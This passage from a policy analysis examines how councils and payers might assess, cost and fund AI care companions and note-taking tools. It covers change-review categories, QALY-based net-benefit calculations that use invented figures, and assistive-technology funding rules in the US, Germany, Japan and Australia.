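| Information it can use | The reminder schedule and 12 months of the user's conversations; no health records |
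| Safeguards | A call to a staffed centre if the user mentions a fall, chest pain or suicide |
| Human role | Centre staff answer within two minutes; a coordinator follows up missed check-ins every weekday |
| Connections | The call centre and one named relative |
| Place in the service | An addition to existing home visits, not a replacement |

The entries on people matter as much as those on software. If the coordinator's post is vacant for three months, the council is no longer providing what the assessors judged, even though the supplier has changed nothing. The out-of-scope entry also matters because a general language model can do many things that nobody has assessed. If a user asks the companion how many tablets to take, the model could easily answer, so the specification should record what prevents this.

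A supplier that regards its full instructions as a trade secret could deposit them with an independent assessor and give the council only the version number and a summary. Someone could still check later what had changed.

### Sorting six changes

Every change should be logged, and there are four possible responses to it. "No action" means the log entry is enough. "Notify" means the supplier tells the council in advance so that the council can object. "Retest" means the new version has to pass a regression test, a fixed set of test cases that the supplier or an assessor runs again after each update. "Reassess" means reconsidering whether the companion is worth having.

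| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a faulty battery display | No action | Conversation and safeguards stay the same |
| The companion starts reading newspapers aloud | Notify | It fits the stated purpose, but could upset some users or displace conversation |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Retest | Any answer could change |
| The companion calls the centre only after a clear statement of an emergency | Retest | It may cut false alarms but miss people who play things down |
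| The council offers the companion to people with moderate dementia | Reassess | The evidence comes from different people |
| The council replaces a weekly home visit with the companion's check-in | Reassess | The companion now has to be as good as a visit |

The last two cases undermine the original assessment the most, even though the software does not change. The supplier may not know about them. A system that relies only on suppliers' notices would miss both, so the council also needs to report changes in its own practice.

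The case of the weaker safeguard is less clear-cut. Hill and colleagues recommend a review after any change to safety measures. A retest can serve as that review if it includes enough staged emergencies, including some in which people mention a fall only in passing. If the new version misses more of them than the original did, the supplier should withdraw the change or accept a full reassessment.

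Replacing the language model is the hardest change to assess. A regression test can show within days whether the companion still recognises emergencies, refuses to give medical advice and follows its instructions, but not whether users are still less lonely. Requiring only a retest therefore assumes that the benefit carries over to any model that passes, which nobody has established for companions.

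HTAi's thresholds offer a partial check, though a single council would struggle to use them. If the benefit fell from 3 points to 2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, the council would need about 1,570 users of each version, old and new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the benefit disappeared, about 175 of each would be enough. A council with 400 companions could therefore detect that a new model had eliminated the benefit, but could not reliably detect that it had reduced the benefit by a third.

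A supplier with several thousand users could better assess a new model by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them first, with their consent, and comparing loneliness in the two groups after three months. This is much easier with software than with drugs or hoists, because the supplier can switch versions remotely. It only works if the model's provider keeps the old model available until the trial ends.

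### Old problems made larger, or a new kind of assessment?

Researchers disagree about whether adaptive AI mostly makes familiar HTA problems worse or requires a different kind of assessment. Hill and colleagues lean towards the first view. NICE already assesses services whose results depend on staffing and local habits, such as schemes that discharge patients early and support them at home. Small changes in how a team runs such a scheme can alter its results even though its name stays the same. Uncertain comparators and evidence from unusually good hospitals are old problems too. Hill and colleagues consider AI distinctive because the product itself changes so often, and sometimes invisibly.

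Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues argue that a single assessment is no longer adequate for digital products, and that assessors should follow them from development to long-term use. Others also see a need for a different approach. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* (Bellini, Calabrò and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review in which almost every article treated AI as an exception to ordinary HTA. However, those articles give the opinions of people who had chosen to write about AI and HTA.

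The hypothetical companion is a fair test of both views. Ordinary HTA methods can handle most of the assessment. An assessor can compare the companion with telephone befriending, measure loneliness, look separately at people with poor hearing, and recommend it for three years while the council learns more. If the council later replaces home visits with the companion, the assessor will need a new comparator, and choosing one is routine.

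The old methods work poorly when the language model changes faster than anyone can run a trial, because all the evidence on loneliness then concerns earlier versions. HTA's standard answer is to use something quick to measure as a stand-in for the outcome that matters, as when doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes. But researchers first have to show that the stand-in predicts the outcome. For companions, that would mean following several models long enough to learn which test results go with less loneliness. Until someone does this, an assessor who approves a new model on test results alone can only make an educated guess about its effect on loneliness.

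The five stages of ASSESS-DHT don't remove that difficulty. If every new model sent the companion back to a trial run, it might never reach the stage at which researchers compare it with other care. If it stayed under surveillance, the assessor would still have to decide how far the old trial's results apply to the new model. The stages are more useful for a product that is still being developed, because they keep buyers from demanding a large trial of a version that will be replaced within a month.

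*Advancing the Assessment of Digital Health Innovation*, by Barcina, van Haasteren and colleagues at the trade association MedTech Europe and several large device companies, compared assessments of more than 15 AI systems in six jurisdictions. HTA bodies had reached different verdicts from similar data, and often asked for more evidence without explaining how to produce it. The companies have an interest in easier approval, and some disagreement is legitimate because countries differ in prices and existing care. But a small supplier can hardly plan a study without knowing what would satisfy the assessors, and adding another framework could make this harder.

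I find the view of Hill and colleagues more convincing, with one reservation. The methods for judging a given version mostly exist. We still lack an organisation that hears about changes, the authority to demand evidence, and a tested link between quick tests and lasting benefit. The first two depend on money and law. Only the third needs new research, and companions depend on it more than on the other two.

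### Whether assessment reaches social care

This may matter little to a council if no HTA body assesses the products it buys. NICE can count effects on social services as well as on the NHS, but its HealthTech programme normally requires a product to have approval as a medical device, and it won't assess a use outside the manufacturer's intended purpose. The programme could therefore assess a pain-scoring app but not a companion that only chats, even if many councils were paying for it.

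Harmala and colleagues classify 17 of NICE's 33 digital evaluations as treatment and the other 16 as diagnosis or monitoring. Mental health and cancer are the most common subjects. The first topics in the National HealthTech Access Programme are a test for oesophageal cancer and AI that reads tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer. These are reasonable priorities for a health service, but they leave out the companions and note-taking tools that social care is buying.

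Germany tried to fill the gap with a second directory, for digital care applications (DiPA) for people who need long-term care. In a 2026 draft regulation, the Federal Ministry of Health acknowledged that the directory still had no products and that few companies had applied. A law passed in December 2025 simplifies the application and review procedures, which may attract more suppliers. But the empty directory shows that creating a legal route into long-term care doesn't by itself lead to assessed products.

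A buyer can still borrow the methods. Bellini and colleagues applied MAS-AI to an Italian hospital's software for scheduling operations, which is neither imaging software nor a medical device. They worked through all nine subjects, although some of the technical checklist didn't fit and the clinical effects were harder to judge. The hospital had developed the software itself and was not yet using it, so the case shows that the method can be used but not that it leads to good decisions.

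A council could go through the same nine subjects for a tool that drafts care assessments, and add a specification and a list of review triggers. Few councils have the staff to do this well for every product. But ten councils considering the same companion could share one specification, one set of test conversations and one assessor. Each council would then only have to check how its own service differed.

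## Calculating whether it is worth the money

Sharing an assessor makes an assessment cheaper, but each council still has to decide whether the assistant is worth its price. Economists often express the answer as net benefit, in pounds per user per year:

net benefit = (value of a QALY × QALYs gained) − added cost

Both the QALYs and the cost are measured against what the person would get without the assistant. If the net benefit is above zero, the assistant should do more good than the same money would do elsewhere. A council choosing between a companion and telephone befriending should calculate the net benefit of each, because both may be above zero and it can only spend the money once.

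In an invented example, a companion gives each user an extra 0.02 QALYs a year, equivalent to about a week in full health. The council values a QALY at £25,000, so the gain is worth £500. The licence costs £300 and support costs £150, which leaves a net benefit of £50 per user each year. The 0.02 figure would have to come from a trial that measured quality of life, because the loneliness effects described earlier don't convert directly into QALYs.

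### Which value of a QALY to use

The value of a QALY is meant to reflect the health that the money could otherwise have bought. NICE generally considers a product in its HealthTech programme cost-effective if it costs less than £20,000 per QALY, according to the December 2025 version of the programme's manual. The committee needs an increasingly strong case as the cost rises above £20,000, and especially above £30,000. It considers how certain the estimate is, which benefits the calculation misses and how the product affects health inequalities.

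A higher range of £25,000 to £35,000 took effect in April 2026, but NICE applies it only to technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines. Ministers can now set this threshold, but the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) limits that power to technology appraisals and guidance on treatments for very rare diseases. NICE proposed using the higher range across all its guidance, but in mid-2026 the government had not yet decided.

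A pain-scoring app in the HealthTech programme is therefore assessed against the lower range, while the few products in the National HealthTech Access Programme are assessed against the higher one because they go through technology appraisal. Neither range binds a council that buys a companion, but the choice of threshold affects the result. The companion in the example has a net benefit of −£50 at £20,000 per QALY and £150 at £30,000.

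### What a bad update costs

The calculation so far assumes that the companion stays as good as it was in the trial. Suppose instead that the supplier updates it four times a year, and that each update has a 10% chance of removing the benefit until someone notices. The expected loss is:

updates per year × chance of a bad update × years until someone notices × yearly benefit

If it takes six months to notice a bad update, the loss is 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × £500 = £100, and the net benefit falls from £50 to −£50. If it takes one month, the loss is about £17 and the net benefit is about £33. The companion breaks even at three months. These figures assume that the supplier restores the benefit as soon as someone notices the problem, and that the council keeps paying in the meantime, though a price clause could change that. The formula slightly overstates the loss when delays are long, because two bad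 updates can overlap. The six-month loss is about £95 after allowing for this.

Each month of delay in detection costs about £17 per user, so detection after one month instead of six is worth about £83 per user, or £33,000 a year for 400 users. But the council shouldn't pay that much for it, because even with detection after one month, the whole programme is worth about £13,000 a year. If the faster monitoring costs the council more than that, it would do better to cancel the companions.

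Few detection methods are both fast and reliable. If the council surveys users' loneliness three months after each update, it will only break even, and that is before the cost of the survey. A regression test is quicker but, as explained earlier, can't yet show whether users are still less lonely.

A large supplier can do better by limiting how many people a bad update can reach. Suppose it has 4,000 users and gives each new version to 400 of them for three months before releasing it to the rest. If it catches every bad version in that time, the expected loss averages £5 per user. But good updates also reach most users three months late.

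### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are invented, and the net benefits are in pounds per user per year.

| Assumption | No bad updates | Noticed after one month | Noticed after six months | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 33 | −50 | 3 months |
| Each update has a 5% chance of being bad | 50 | 42 | 0 | 6 months |
| A bad update harms users as much as the companion normally helps | 50 | 17 | −150 | 6 weeks |
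| Support costs £40 more | 10 | −7 | −90 | 18 days |
| A QALY is worth £20,000 | −50 | −63 | −130 | None |
| A QALY is worth £30,000 | 150 | 130 | 30 | 7½ months |

More frequent updates also shorten the break-even delay. If the supplier updates the companion monthly and each update is still 10% likely to be bad, the delay falls to one month. Smaller updates may each be less risky, but a supplier who argues this should have test results to support it.

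Rare, severe harm can matter more than any of these changes. Suppose a new model fails to call for help after some strokes, and each year one user in 1,000 loses two QALYs as a result. The lost health is worth an average of £50 per user, enough to cancel the whole net benefit. The 175-person trial arm described earlier could have recorded no missed emergencies even if the true rate were about 17 times as high.

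For products that change quickly, NICE suggests calculating a "switching value", the point at which a change in one input would reverse the decision. NICE guidance can then list the performance that later versions must maintain. In the original example, the companion costs £450 a year, so at £25,000 per QALY it must produce a gain of at least 0.018 QALYs to be worth the money. This is only a tenth below the example's gain of 0.02.

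A council couldn't detect such a small decline. If the gain of 0.02 QALYs is proportional to the 3-point reduction in loneliness used earlier, a 10% decline would be 0.3 points, and detecting it would take about 17,400 users of each version. A switching value is much more useful for something easier to measure, such as the share of falls that a sensor detects. A council buying AI companions is safer choosing a product with a large enough margin that small declines don't matter.

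The same formula applies when an assistant is cheaper but worse than existing care. Suppose the council replaces a weekly visit costing £20 with the companion. It saves £1,040 on visits and spends £450 on the companion, leaving it £590 better off. If the user loses 0.03 QALYs overall from the change, that loss is worth £750, and the net benefit is −£160 even though the council's budget shows a saving.

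### Costs that buyers forget

A supplier's price often covers little more than access to the software. Hill and colleagues argue that the licence fee rarely reflects the full cost of frontier AI, because safe use requires continuing work such as checking performance, auditing outputs, validating updates, managing cybersecurity and retraining staff. They compare this to an implant, for which assessors routinely count the cost of follow-up appointments and complications. The table shows one way to arrive at the £150 for support, assuming 400 users and a three-year contract. These figures are also invented.

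| Cost | What the council pays | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with the call centre and care records | £24,000 once | £20 |
| Training, including new staff | £8,000 a year | £20 |
| Visits to explain the companion and check consent | One £30 visit per user a year | £30 |
| Monitoring, including checks of sampled conversations | £10,000 a year | £25 |
| Retesting after updates | Four tests a year at £2,000 each | £20 |
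| Extra demand created by alerts | One needless £35 visit per user a year | £35 |

If the council had counted only the licence, it would have expected a net benefit of £200 instead of £50. Some of these costs, such as monitoring and retesting, barely depend on the number of users. If ten councils of this size shared that work, its combined cost would fall from £45 per user to £4.50, and the net benefit would rise to about £90. A council with 40 users that did the same work alone would pay £450 per user for it, as much as the licence and all the support together cost per user in the original example.

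Even correct alerts can increase demand for care. A monitor that detects early signs of infection may lead to a GP visit, a test and a course of antibiotics. Some residents will avoid a hospital stay, while others would have recovered without treatment. Hill and colleagues compare this to screening, where finding more cases raises costs immediately and the health benefits come later, if at all. Any savings may also go to the local hospital instead of the council that paid for the monitor.

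The licence fee can also depend on use, because some suppliers charge by how much people use the system rather than per user. The GPT-3.5 upgrade mentioned earlier greatly lengthened care home residents' sessions, which would have raised the bill about 18-fold under per-minute pricing.

Hill and colleagues want economic models to test different assumptions about update frequency, monitoring, growth in use and how long benefits last, instead of relying on a single estimate. They also warn that averages can hide large differences between sites. A care home with unreliable internet and high staff turnover will spend more on a product and benefit less from it. A council can probably estimate the local cost of connecting and securing a product better than NICE can, since it can ask its own IT team what the last installation cost.

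### Saved staff time

Suppliers of note-taking tools usually base their case on staff time, but freeing that time is valuable only if staff use it productively. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* gives an example of a tool that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nurses' time, worth £75,000 at £50 an hour. The employer still pays the nurses for those hours, so the net benefit is £50,000 only if they use all of the time productively. The tool breaks even if they use a third of it productively. If they use none, the tool costs £25,000 and saves nothing.

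How the saved time is divided also matters. Suppose 20 social workers each save ten minutes a day. Over 220 working days that comes to about 730 hours, or nearly £37,000 at £50 an hour, yet no one saves enough time in a day to visit another client. If the team can reorganise its work so that each person gets the week's 50 minutes in one block, a visit becomes possible. York Health Economics Consortium points out that even two spare minutes may improve a worker's wellbeing. That is a real benefit, but the council shouldn't count it as a cash saving.

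Staff also may not spend the saved time as a manager expects. The same article cites a Health Foundation survey that asked clinicians what they would do with one extra hour. The most common answer was direct patient care, at 27%, followed by reducing overtime, at 17%. Reducing overtime saves the employer money if the overtime is paid, but many care staff work late unpaid, in which case the staff benefit instead.

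Hill and colleagues suggest tracing each claim step by step. For a note-taking tool, the council would first measure the time saved after social workhave corrected the drafts. It would then check whether social workers complete more assessments or people wait less, and finally estimate what shorter waits are worth to those people. The time savings that councils report are only the first step. The final estimate should include the uncertainty from every step. The council should also avoid counting the same benefit twice, as it would if it valued a saved hour at £50 and then added the value of the visit that the social worker made in that hour.

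### What QALYs leave out

Most QALYs in NICE's work come from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. None of these covers company, so an AI companion's main benefit may not show up in the score. NICE is also introducing a new set of values for converting answers to the questionnaire's five-level version into scores, so a council shouldn't compare one supplier's result under the old values with another's under the new ones.

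Several other questionnaires come closer to what long-term care is for.

| Measure | What it covers | Difficulty for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ASCOT | Eight parts of life, including social contact, control and dignity | NICE did not set its cost-effectiveness range for these scores |
| ICECAP-O | Older people's attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control | Zero means having none of these, not death, so the scores can't be used as QALYs |
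| EQ-HWB, short version | Nine subjects, including loneliness, control and exhaustion as well as mobility and pain | It is newer, so there are fewer results to compare with |
| ASCOT-Carer | A relative's own time, social life, control and support | It covers only the relative |

ASCOT is probably the best choice for a companion, used alongside EQ-5D so that the council can compare the result with health spending. The council shouldn't add the two gains together, because both questionnaires ask about things such as self-care. If it values an ASCOT gain at £25,000 per year of ideal quality of life, it should say that it chose this figure itself.

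Counting the effects on relatives can change the result more than any refinement to the estimate of software costs. If a daughter gains 0.01 QALYs a year because the companion makes her worry less, that adds £250, five times the net benefit in the original example. An assistant that wakes her with false alarms could easily reduce her QALYs by as much.

When the calculation misses a benefit, NICE asks assessors to say so, to measure the benefit in some other way where possible, and to discuss how it might affect health and costs. A council can also calculate how much the missing benefits would need to be worth to justify buying the companion. If the net benefit is −£50, they would need to be worth at least £50 a year, or about £1 a week. Many people would consider a year of company worth that. But the council must make the same allowance for the lunch club or befriending service it could fund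 instead, whose benefits QALYs also miss.

### Checking a supplier's calculation

A council will often first see these sums in a supplier's business case. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024), known as CHEERS-AI, adapts a general reporting standard for economic evaluations to products that use AI. According to Hill and colleagues, it responds to a common weakness in published evaluations, which often don't make clear how the AI works or how it changes people's care. Without that information, a reader can't tell what the study has costed.

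pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations* describes CHEERS-AI as a checklist of factors that could affect cost-effectiveness. It is useful for that, but it remains a standard for reporting. A supplier could follow it fully and still assume that every saved minute is worth money and that no update ever fails.

The council should therefore ask for the working spreadsheet as well as the report. NICE requires full access to the code of a company's economic model, and may disregard a model it can't run in standard software such as Excel. With the same access, the council could enter its own staff costs, add a loss from bad updates and see how soon the net benefit disappears.

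## Learning from how assistive technology is funded

An AI care assistant can seem worth the money and still reach nobody because no payer has the power to fund it. Payers have faced this problem for decades with assistive technology, which means products that maintain or improve a person's functioning, such as wheelchairs, speech devices and care beds. They usually set a rule for a type of product, and a professional then judges whether a particular person needs one. They rarely calculate a cost per QALY for these products.

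### Medicare's five conditions

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people, can pay only for categories of care that Congress has defined. Equipment for use at home has to count as "durable medical equipment". The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a product to meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions, as listed in CMS's *Speech Generating Devices* (2015), to a companion robot that mainly chats.

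| Condition | Does the companion meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can withstand repeated use | Probably, if the supplier can erase one person's data before the next person uses it |
| It has an expected life of at least three years | Probably, as far as the hardware goes |
| It primarily and customarily serves a medical purpose | No; people mainly use it for company |
| It is generally not useful without an illness or injury | No; a healthy person living alone might enjoy it |
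| It is appropriate for use in the home | Yes |

A companion's memory of its user may not prevent it from qualifying as durable equipment. CMS considers equipment durable if successive patients could rent it. Speech devices meet this test, even though they often contain phrases specific to one patient, because someone can reprogram them.

The three-year condition is of little use for judging an AI product, because a robot's casing may easily last that long while the supplier replaces the language model a dozen times. The casing may also outlast the supplier, leaving the patient with a robot that still lights up but can no longer talk.

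The companion fails the conditions on medical purpose and usefulness. CMS does not accept equipment with only a remote medical use, so it would not be enough for a supplier to argue that loneliness damages health. Healthy people get lonely too, so the companion would also be useful to them. Even a product that met all five conditions would qualify in a patient's home but not in a hospital or skilled nursing facility, under the legal definition summarised in CMS's *DME & Supplies & Accessories Used with DME*.

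Regional contractors decide whether to cover equipment that fits none of the listed categories. Under CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD) 280.16 Power Seat Elevation Equipment on Power Wheelchairs* (2023), they must consider whether the FDA has approved the item for marketing and whether experts generally regard it as safe and effective. An AI companion sold as a wellness product, which the FDA has never examined, would be at a disadvantage.

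### How speech devices were allowed to send email

Medicare has already had to decide whether to pay for a general-purpose technology that some disabled people need. A speech-generating device speaks for someone who can't, for example a person with the nerve disease ALS who spells out words by looking at letters on a screen. Until 2001, Medicare regarded these devices as "convenience items" and did not pay for them. It then began to cover them, but only if they did nothing except generate speech, so a device that could also run a word processor did not qualify. If someone used speech software on an ordinary laptop, Medicare would pay for the software but not the laptop.

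By 2014, many users were emailing and texting their doctors and caregivers from their speech devices. Medicare planned to refuse to cover any device that could email, text, access the internet or control things in the home. According to *Medicare Coverage of Speech Generating Devices (SGD)*, an appeal to people with ALS and their supporters, Medicare would have refused even if patients paid for those features themselves. Disability Scoop reports that people with disabilities, lawmakers and manufacturers protested, and the agency reopened the rule and received 2,290 comments in a month.

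Under the July 2015 rule, a speech device can have other functions as long as only a person with a severe speech impairment uses it, and mainly to generate speech. Medicare pays for email, text and phone messages because they let the person "speak" to someone who is not in the room, such as, in CMS's example, telling a caregiver who is out that pain has become unbearable. Medicare does not pay for video calls, general internet access, games or switching on the lights, and still excludes tablets. USSAAC (2015), an American society for people who communicate with such devices, welcomed the rule as a return to the coverage of 2001 to 2013, with a wider definition of speech.

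This precedent is encouraging for some AI products. A device that uses a language model to turn a few typed words into a full spoken sentence compensates for a severe impairment, and the model's general abilities should not disqualify the device.

The precedent is much less useful for AI companions. CMS could cover a speech device's email function and leave the patient to pay for the spreadsheet, because they were separate features. In a companion, one language model produces the reminders, the jokes and the answers about pills, so a payer can't easily fund one and exclude the others.

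Emergency alerts don't solve the problem either. CMS distinguished speech devices from "safety or precautionary alert devices for reporting accidents that may or may not happen". A fall detector is useful only if its owner falls, while a person who can't speak always needs to communicate. By that reasoning, a companion's ability to call for help is precautionary, however valuable it is.

The rule also covers the ability to download updates to the funded features, but sets no test for those updates. That was reasonable in 2015, when an update might have added a clearer voice. Updates to a language model that completes a disabled person's sentences are riskier, because they can change what the person appears to want. For example, a new version might expand "tired, stop" into a request to end treatment when the person meant the exercise session.

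### How a wheelchair function became medical

Medicare's treatment of power seat elevation, which raises wheelchair users while they stay seated, shows how a payer can come to fund a function it once refused. In 2006, Medicare considered the iBOT, a wheelchair that could climb stairs and lift its user. Medicare refused to treat the lifting as medical because lifting served the same purpose as equipment that helps anybody reach a high shelf or talk to a standing person at eye level.

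Campaigners kept pressing for Medicare to cover seat elevation in power wheelchairs. The ITEM Coalition (2019), which campaigns for better Medicare coverage of equipment, had met the head of CMS about it in 2013. In *Seat Elevation Systems as an Accessory to Power Wheelchairs (Group 3)* (2023), CMS accepted a different purpose for seat elevation, which was to help people move safely between the wheelchair and a bed or toilet.

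The argument was that a rising wheelchair seat should reduce pain and injury because it can be made level with the surface the user is moving to. Wheelchair users make about 8 to 20 such transfers a day. An average bed is 24 inches high and an average wheelchair seat 19, so users have to push themselves up onto the bed with their arms, which strains their shoulders. A study of 120 people found transfers easiest when the two surfaces were nearly level.

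The evidence for these steps was uneven. CMS found no studies of wheelchair users standing up from seats of different heights, so it relied on studies of people rising from ordinary chairs. It concluded only that seat elevation "could decrease" shoulder injury. NICE would probably have asked for a comparison of people with and without seat elevation, but such a trial would have taken years. The mechanics of raising a seat are also much better understood than how to relieve loneliness.

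CMS received 3,601 public comments in the first round, and nobody objected to classing the equipment as medical. Users said it helped with transfers, reaching and making eye contact. Under the final rule, CMS pays if the person needs the function for transfers, or for reaching during activities such as washing and dressing, and a specialist has confirmed that they can use it safely at home. Reaching, which had counted against the iBOT, now qualifies, but eye-level conversation does not.

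That omission suggests that Medicare will fund help with daily tasks long before it funds help with social contact. It would be more likely to cover an assistant that guides a person with early dementia through getting dressed than one that keeps the same person company. The supplier would still need evidence that the guidance worked, and the equipment would still have to be of little use to healthy people.

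The final rule covered only complex power wheelchairs and left decisions about simpler ones to the contractors. In February 2026, one of these contractors, CGS Medicare (2026), announced a proposal to refuse seat elevation on simpler chairs, based on the best available evidence. According to *New LCDs Released for Power Mobility & Wheelchair Options* (Wolfson, 2026), the contractors will instead pay for it from 20 December 2026 for people who meet a list of criteria, including needing help with at least half the effort of transfers or daily activities.

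That decision came about 13 years after the campaigners met the head of CMS. A companion updated four times a year would have had 52 new versions in that time.

### Medicaid's more open route

Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund for people with low incomes, is much more flexible. Under home and community waivers, a state can offer services to people who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution, as long as the average cost is no higher than that of institutional care. Each state writes its own list of services, subject to federal approval. These lists often include home modifications, emergency alarms and assistive technology, and some include remote monitoring.

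Services covered by the waivers don't have to be primarily medical. A care coordinator draws up a plan with the person, and they review it at least once a year. The plan can include a monthly fee for an emergency alarm, so the waivers already have a way to pay for subscriptions. For a companion robot, the coordinator would ask whether it helps the person live at home, which is closer to the right question than whether it is medical equipment.

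The same openness lets a product enter a waiver with very little evidence. Federal officials approve the state's description of a service, but each product bought under it may go untested. States can also limit the number of places, so many people wait for years. A person who moves to another state may lose the service. Some state purchases of companions have used the budgets of ageing offices instead of waivers.

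### Germany's directories

In Germany, independent assessors visit people who apply for long-term care insurance benefits and recommend one of five care grades. Insurers can then fund products from a directory of aids, including care beds and emergency call systems. They often lend large items, and they pay a fixed monthly amount towards emergency call systems. To get a product listed, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe, works and meets quality requirements.

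Germany's digital care applications (DiPA) have their own directory. Unlike DiGA health apps, they don't have to be medical devices, so a companion that only chats is not excluded for lacking that status. Albert (2026), in slides for an Austrian conference on AI and care, lists the care benefits a DiPA may claim, including mobility, self-care, running a household, and organising daily life and social contacts. Germany therefore recognises social contact as a benefit of care, which Medicare's equipment rules do not.

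Under a reform that took effect in 2026, relieving relatives also counts. BVMed's *Stellungnahme Erste Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Pflegeanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026) asked the government to state explicitly that this includes sensor alerts, such as a warning that someone has left their bed. The final wording does not mention these alerts.

The reform also introduced trial listings for products without proof of benefit. Under Bundesgesetzblatt's *Erste Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Pflegeanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), in force since 1 July, the manufacturer can instead submit an analysis of how people use the product and a scientific plan for evaluating it. According to Albert, the trial lasts 12 months, and the manufacturer can apply for one extension of up to 12 more. If the trial fails, the regulator removes the product. The manufacturer can reapply only after at least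 a year and with new evidence, and it cannot have a second trial, according to BAGFW (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's welfare organisations.

These rules give manufacturers a reason to take the trial seriously, but a companion updated four times a year could go through eight versions in a two-year trial. As with DiGA, manufacturers must report significant changes.

An insurer first approves a DiPA for up to six months, and extends the approval if the person uses it and it serves its purpose. This gives each user a trial period, which is one of the best ideas in any of these schemes.

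So far, hardly anyone has been able to benefit from it. *Bis zu 840 Euro im Jahr* (Hitzemann, 2026), a July article in a Berlin newspaper, explained how to claim up to €70 a month, the cap since January. That would cover the minimum of $40 a month that private customers pay for ElliQ. But insurers can pay only for listed applications, and the directory was still empty in June. Producing evidence costs manufacturers much more than the application fees of €3,000 to €9,900, and they can't know how many people will use a benefit that nobody has used before. The fees are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the directory was empty.

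### Japan and Australia

Japanese municipalities certify how much care a person needs, using a standard survey, a doctor's opinion and a panel's decision. A care manager then writes a plan, and an equipment adviser helps choose and fit the products. Users rent most equipment by the month through long-term care insurance and normally pay 10% to 30% of the price. The adviser checks on the person during the rental and can replace a walking frame that no longer suits them.

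The equipment has to fall into a category on a national list, and experts advising Japan's health ministry consider proposals for new categories. As in the United States, ordinary household goods don't qualify. The list includes sensors that warn relatives when a person with dementia tries to leave the house. If the sensor also has a separable communication function, the insurance pays only for the sensor, much as Medicare pays for a device's speech function but not for video calls. In 2022, Japan added a device that senses how full the bladder is and prompts a trip to the toilet. Conversational robots have no category of their own.

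Care homes instead get subsidies from local funds to buy robots and other care technology, such as lifting devices and monitors. Since 2024, homes that use such technology to improve how they work can also claim an extra monthly payment of about ¥100 or ¥1,000 for each resident. Both rates require homes to submit data every year. To get the higher rate, homes must also use several technologies and show results in measures such as working hours and residents' wellbeing.

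This payment suits products that change, because it depends on the care home's performance and not on which version of a monitor it uses. If an update makes a monitor worse, the home has a financial reason to notice. But a home's results also depend on its staffing and how frail its residents are. The wellbeing data matter because a manager could improve the figures on working hours by neglecting residents.

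Australia replaced its main home care programmes for older people in November 2025 and introduced a separate scheme for assistive technology and home modifications. An aged care assessor decides how much equipment funding a person needs. At launch, the scheme had three equipment funding tiers, of up to A$500, A$2,000 and A$15,000, and people in the top tier could get more if they showed a need for it. The money is normally available for 12 months. A national list sets out which types of product qualify, and an occupational therapist or similar professional has to prescribe the riskier ones. The money can also pay for setting up the product, training and follow-up.

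A fixed sum works better for buying a shower chair than for paying for a subscription. If a companion qualified and cost A$60 a month, it would come to A$720 a year, more than the lowest tier provides. The person would also need new funding after a year, when they might already be attached to the companion.

| Scheme | Who assesses need | Evidence about the product | Payment | When the product changes |
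|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare equipment | A doctor or other clinician; a specialist for some items | That its type meets the definition and is medically necessary | Purchase or rental | A new function may need a new decision; routine updates don't |
| Medicaid waiver | A care coordinator, with the person | Whatever the state requires | One-off or monthly | The yearly plan review may pick it up |
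| German aids directory | Independent assessors and the insurer | Safety, function and quality | Loan, purchase or monthly fee | The manufacturer reports it |
| DiPA | Independent assessors and the insurer | A care benefit, or a plan to prove one | Monthly, up to €70 | The manufacturer reports significant changes |
| Japan, at home | The municipality, a care manager and an equipment adviser | That it fits a listed category | Mostly monthly rental | The adviser can swap the item |
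| Japan, in care homes | The care home | The home's own yearly results | Purchase subsidy and monthly payment | Poorer results may cost the home money |
| Australia | An aged care assessor; a therapist for riskier items | That it fits the national list | A fixed budget, usually for 12 months | No automatic review |

### Fitting the product to the person

Assistive technology services have learned to consider whether the person will still be using the product next year, which software buyers often neglect to do. In *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment* (1993), Phillips and Zhao surveyed 227 American adults with disabilities and found that they had given up 29% of their devices. People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it performed poorly, if their needs had changed, or if it had been easy to get.

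The survey predates care software, and some people gave up devices because they no longer needed them. But the finding about easily obtained devices should concern anyone buying companions in bulk. If a council buys 400 licences at £300 a year and 29% of users stop using theirs, it wastes nearly £35,000 a year unless it can cancel or reassign those licences. The council could detect most of this waste from usage figures, although these may overstate use if a companion talks when nobody is there.

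The World Health Organization's *A manual for public procurement of assistive products, accessories, spare parts and related services* (2021) treats related services as part of the purchase. A cheap wheelchair is a poor buy if nobody is available to adjust or repair it. WHO's training for people who provide simple assistive products follows the same principle, with four steps: select, fit, use and follow up.

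All four apply to a companion. Before selecting one, a worker should find out whether the person wants to talk to a machine, can hear it, and understands what it records. Fitting includes setting the language, volume and speed of speech, and agreeing which relatives it may contact. The person should then practise calling for help while the worker is still there. Follow-up needs to change the most. A wheelchair service returns when the person has changed, for example after a stroke. A companion service should also return when the product has changed, because a new model may speak faster or no longer have a record that its user dislikes being called by her first name.

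Repair also needs rethinking for AI care assistants. A council can keep spare wheels for a wheelchair, but if an update causes problems with an assistant, the council needs the previous version of the software, which may no longer be available.

### Where the equipment model fits badly

Fixed lists give people a clear entitlement and protect budgets, but they are slow to change and describe products by type. Two companions in the same category could run on different language models and behave quite differently. If the payer lists the category without setting a performance standard, it will fund both.

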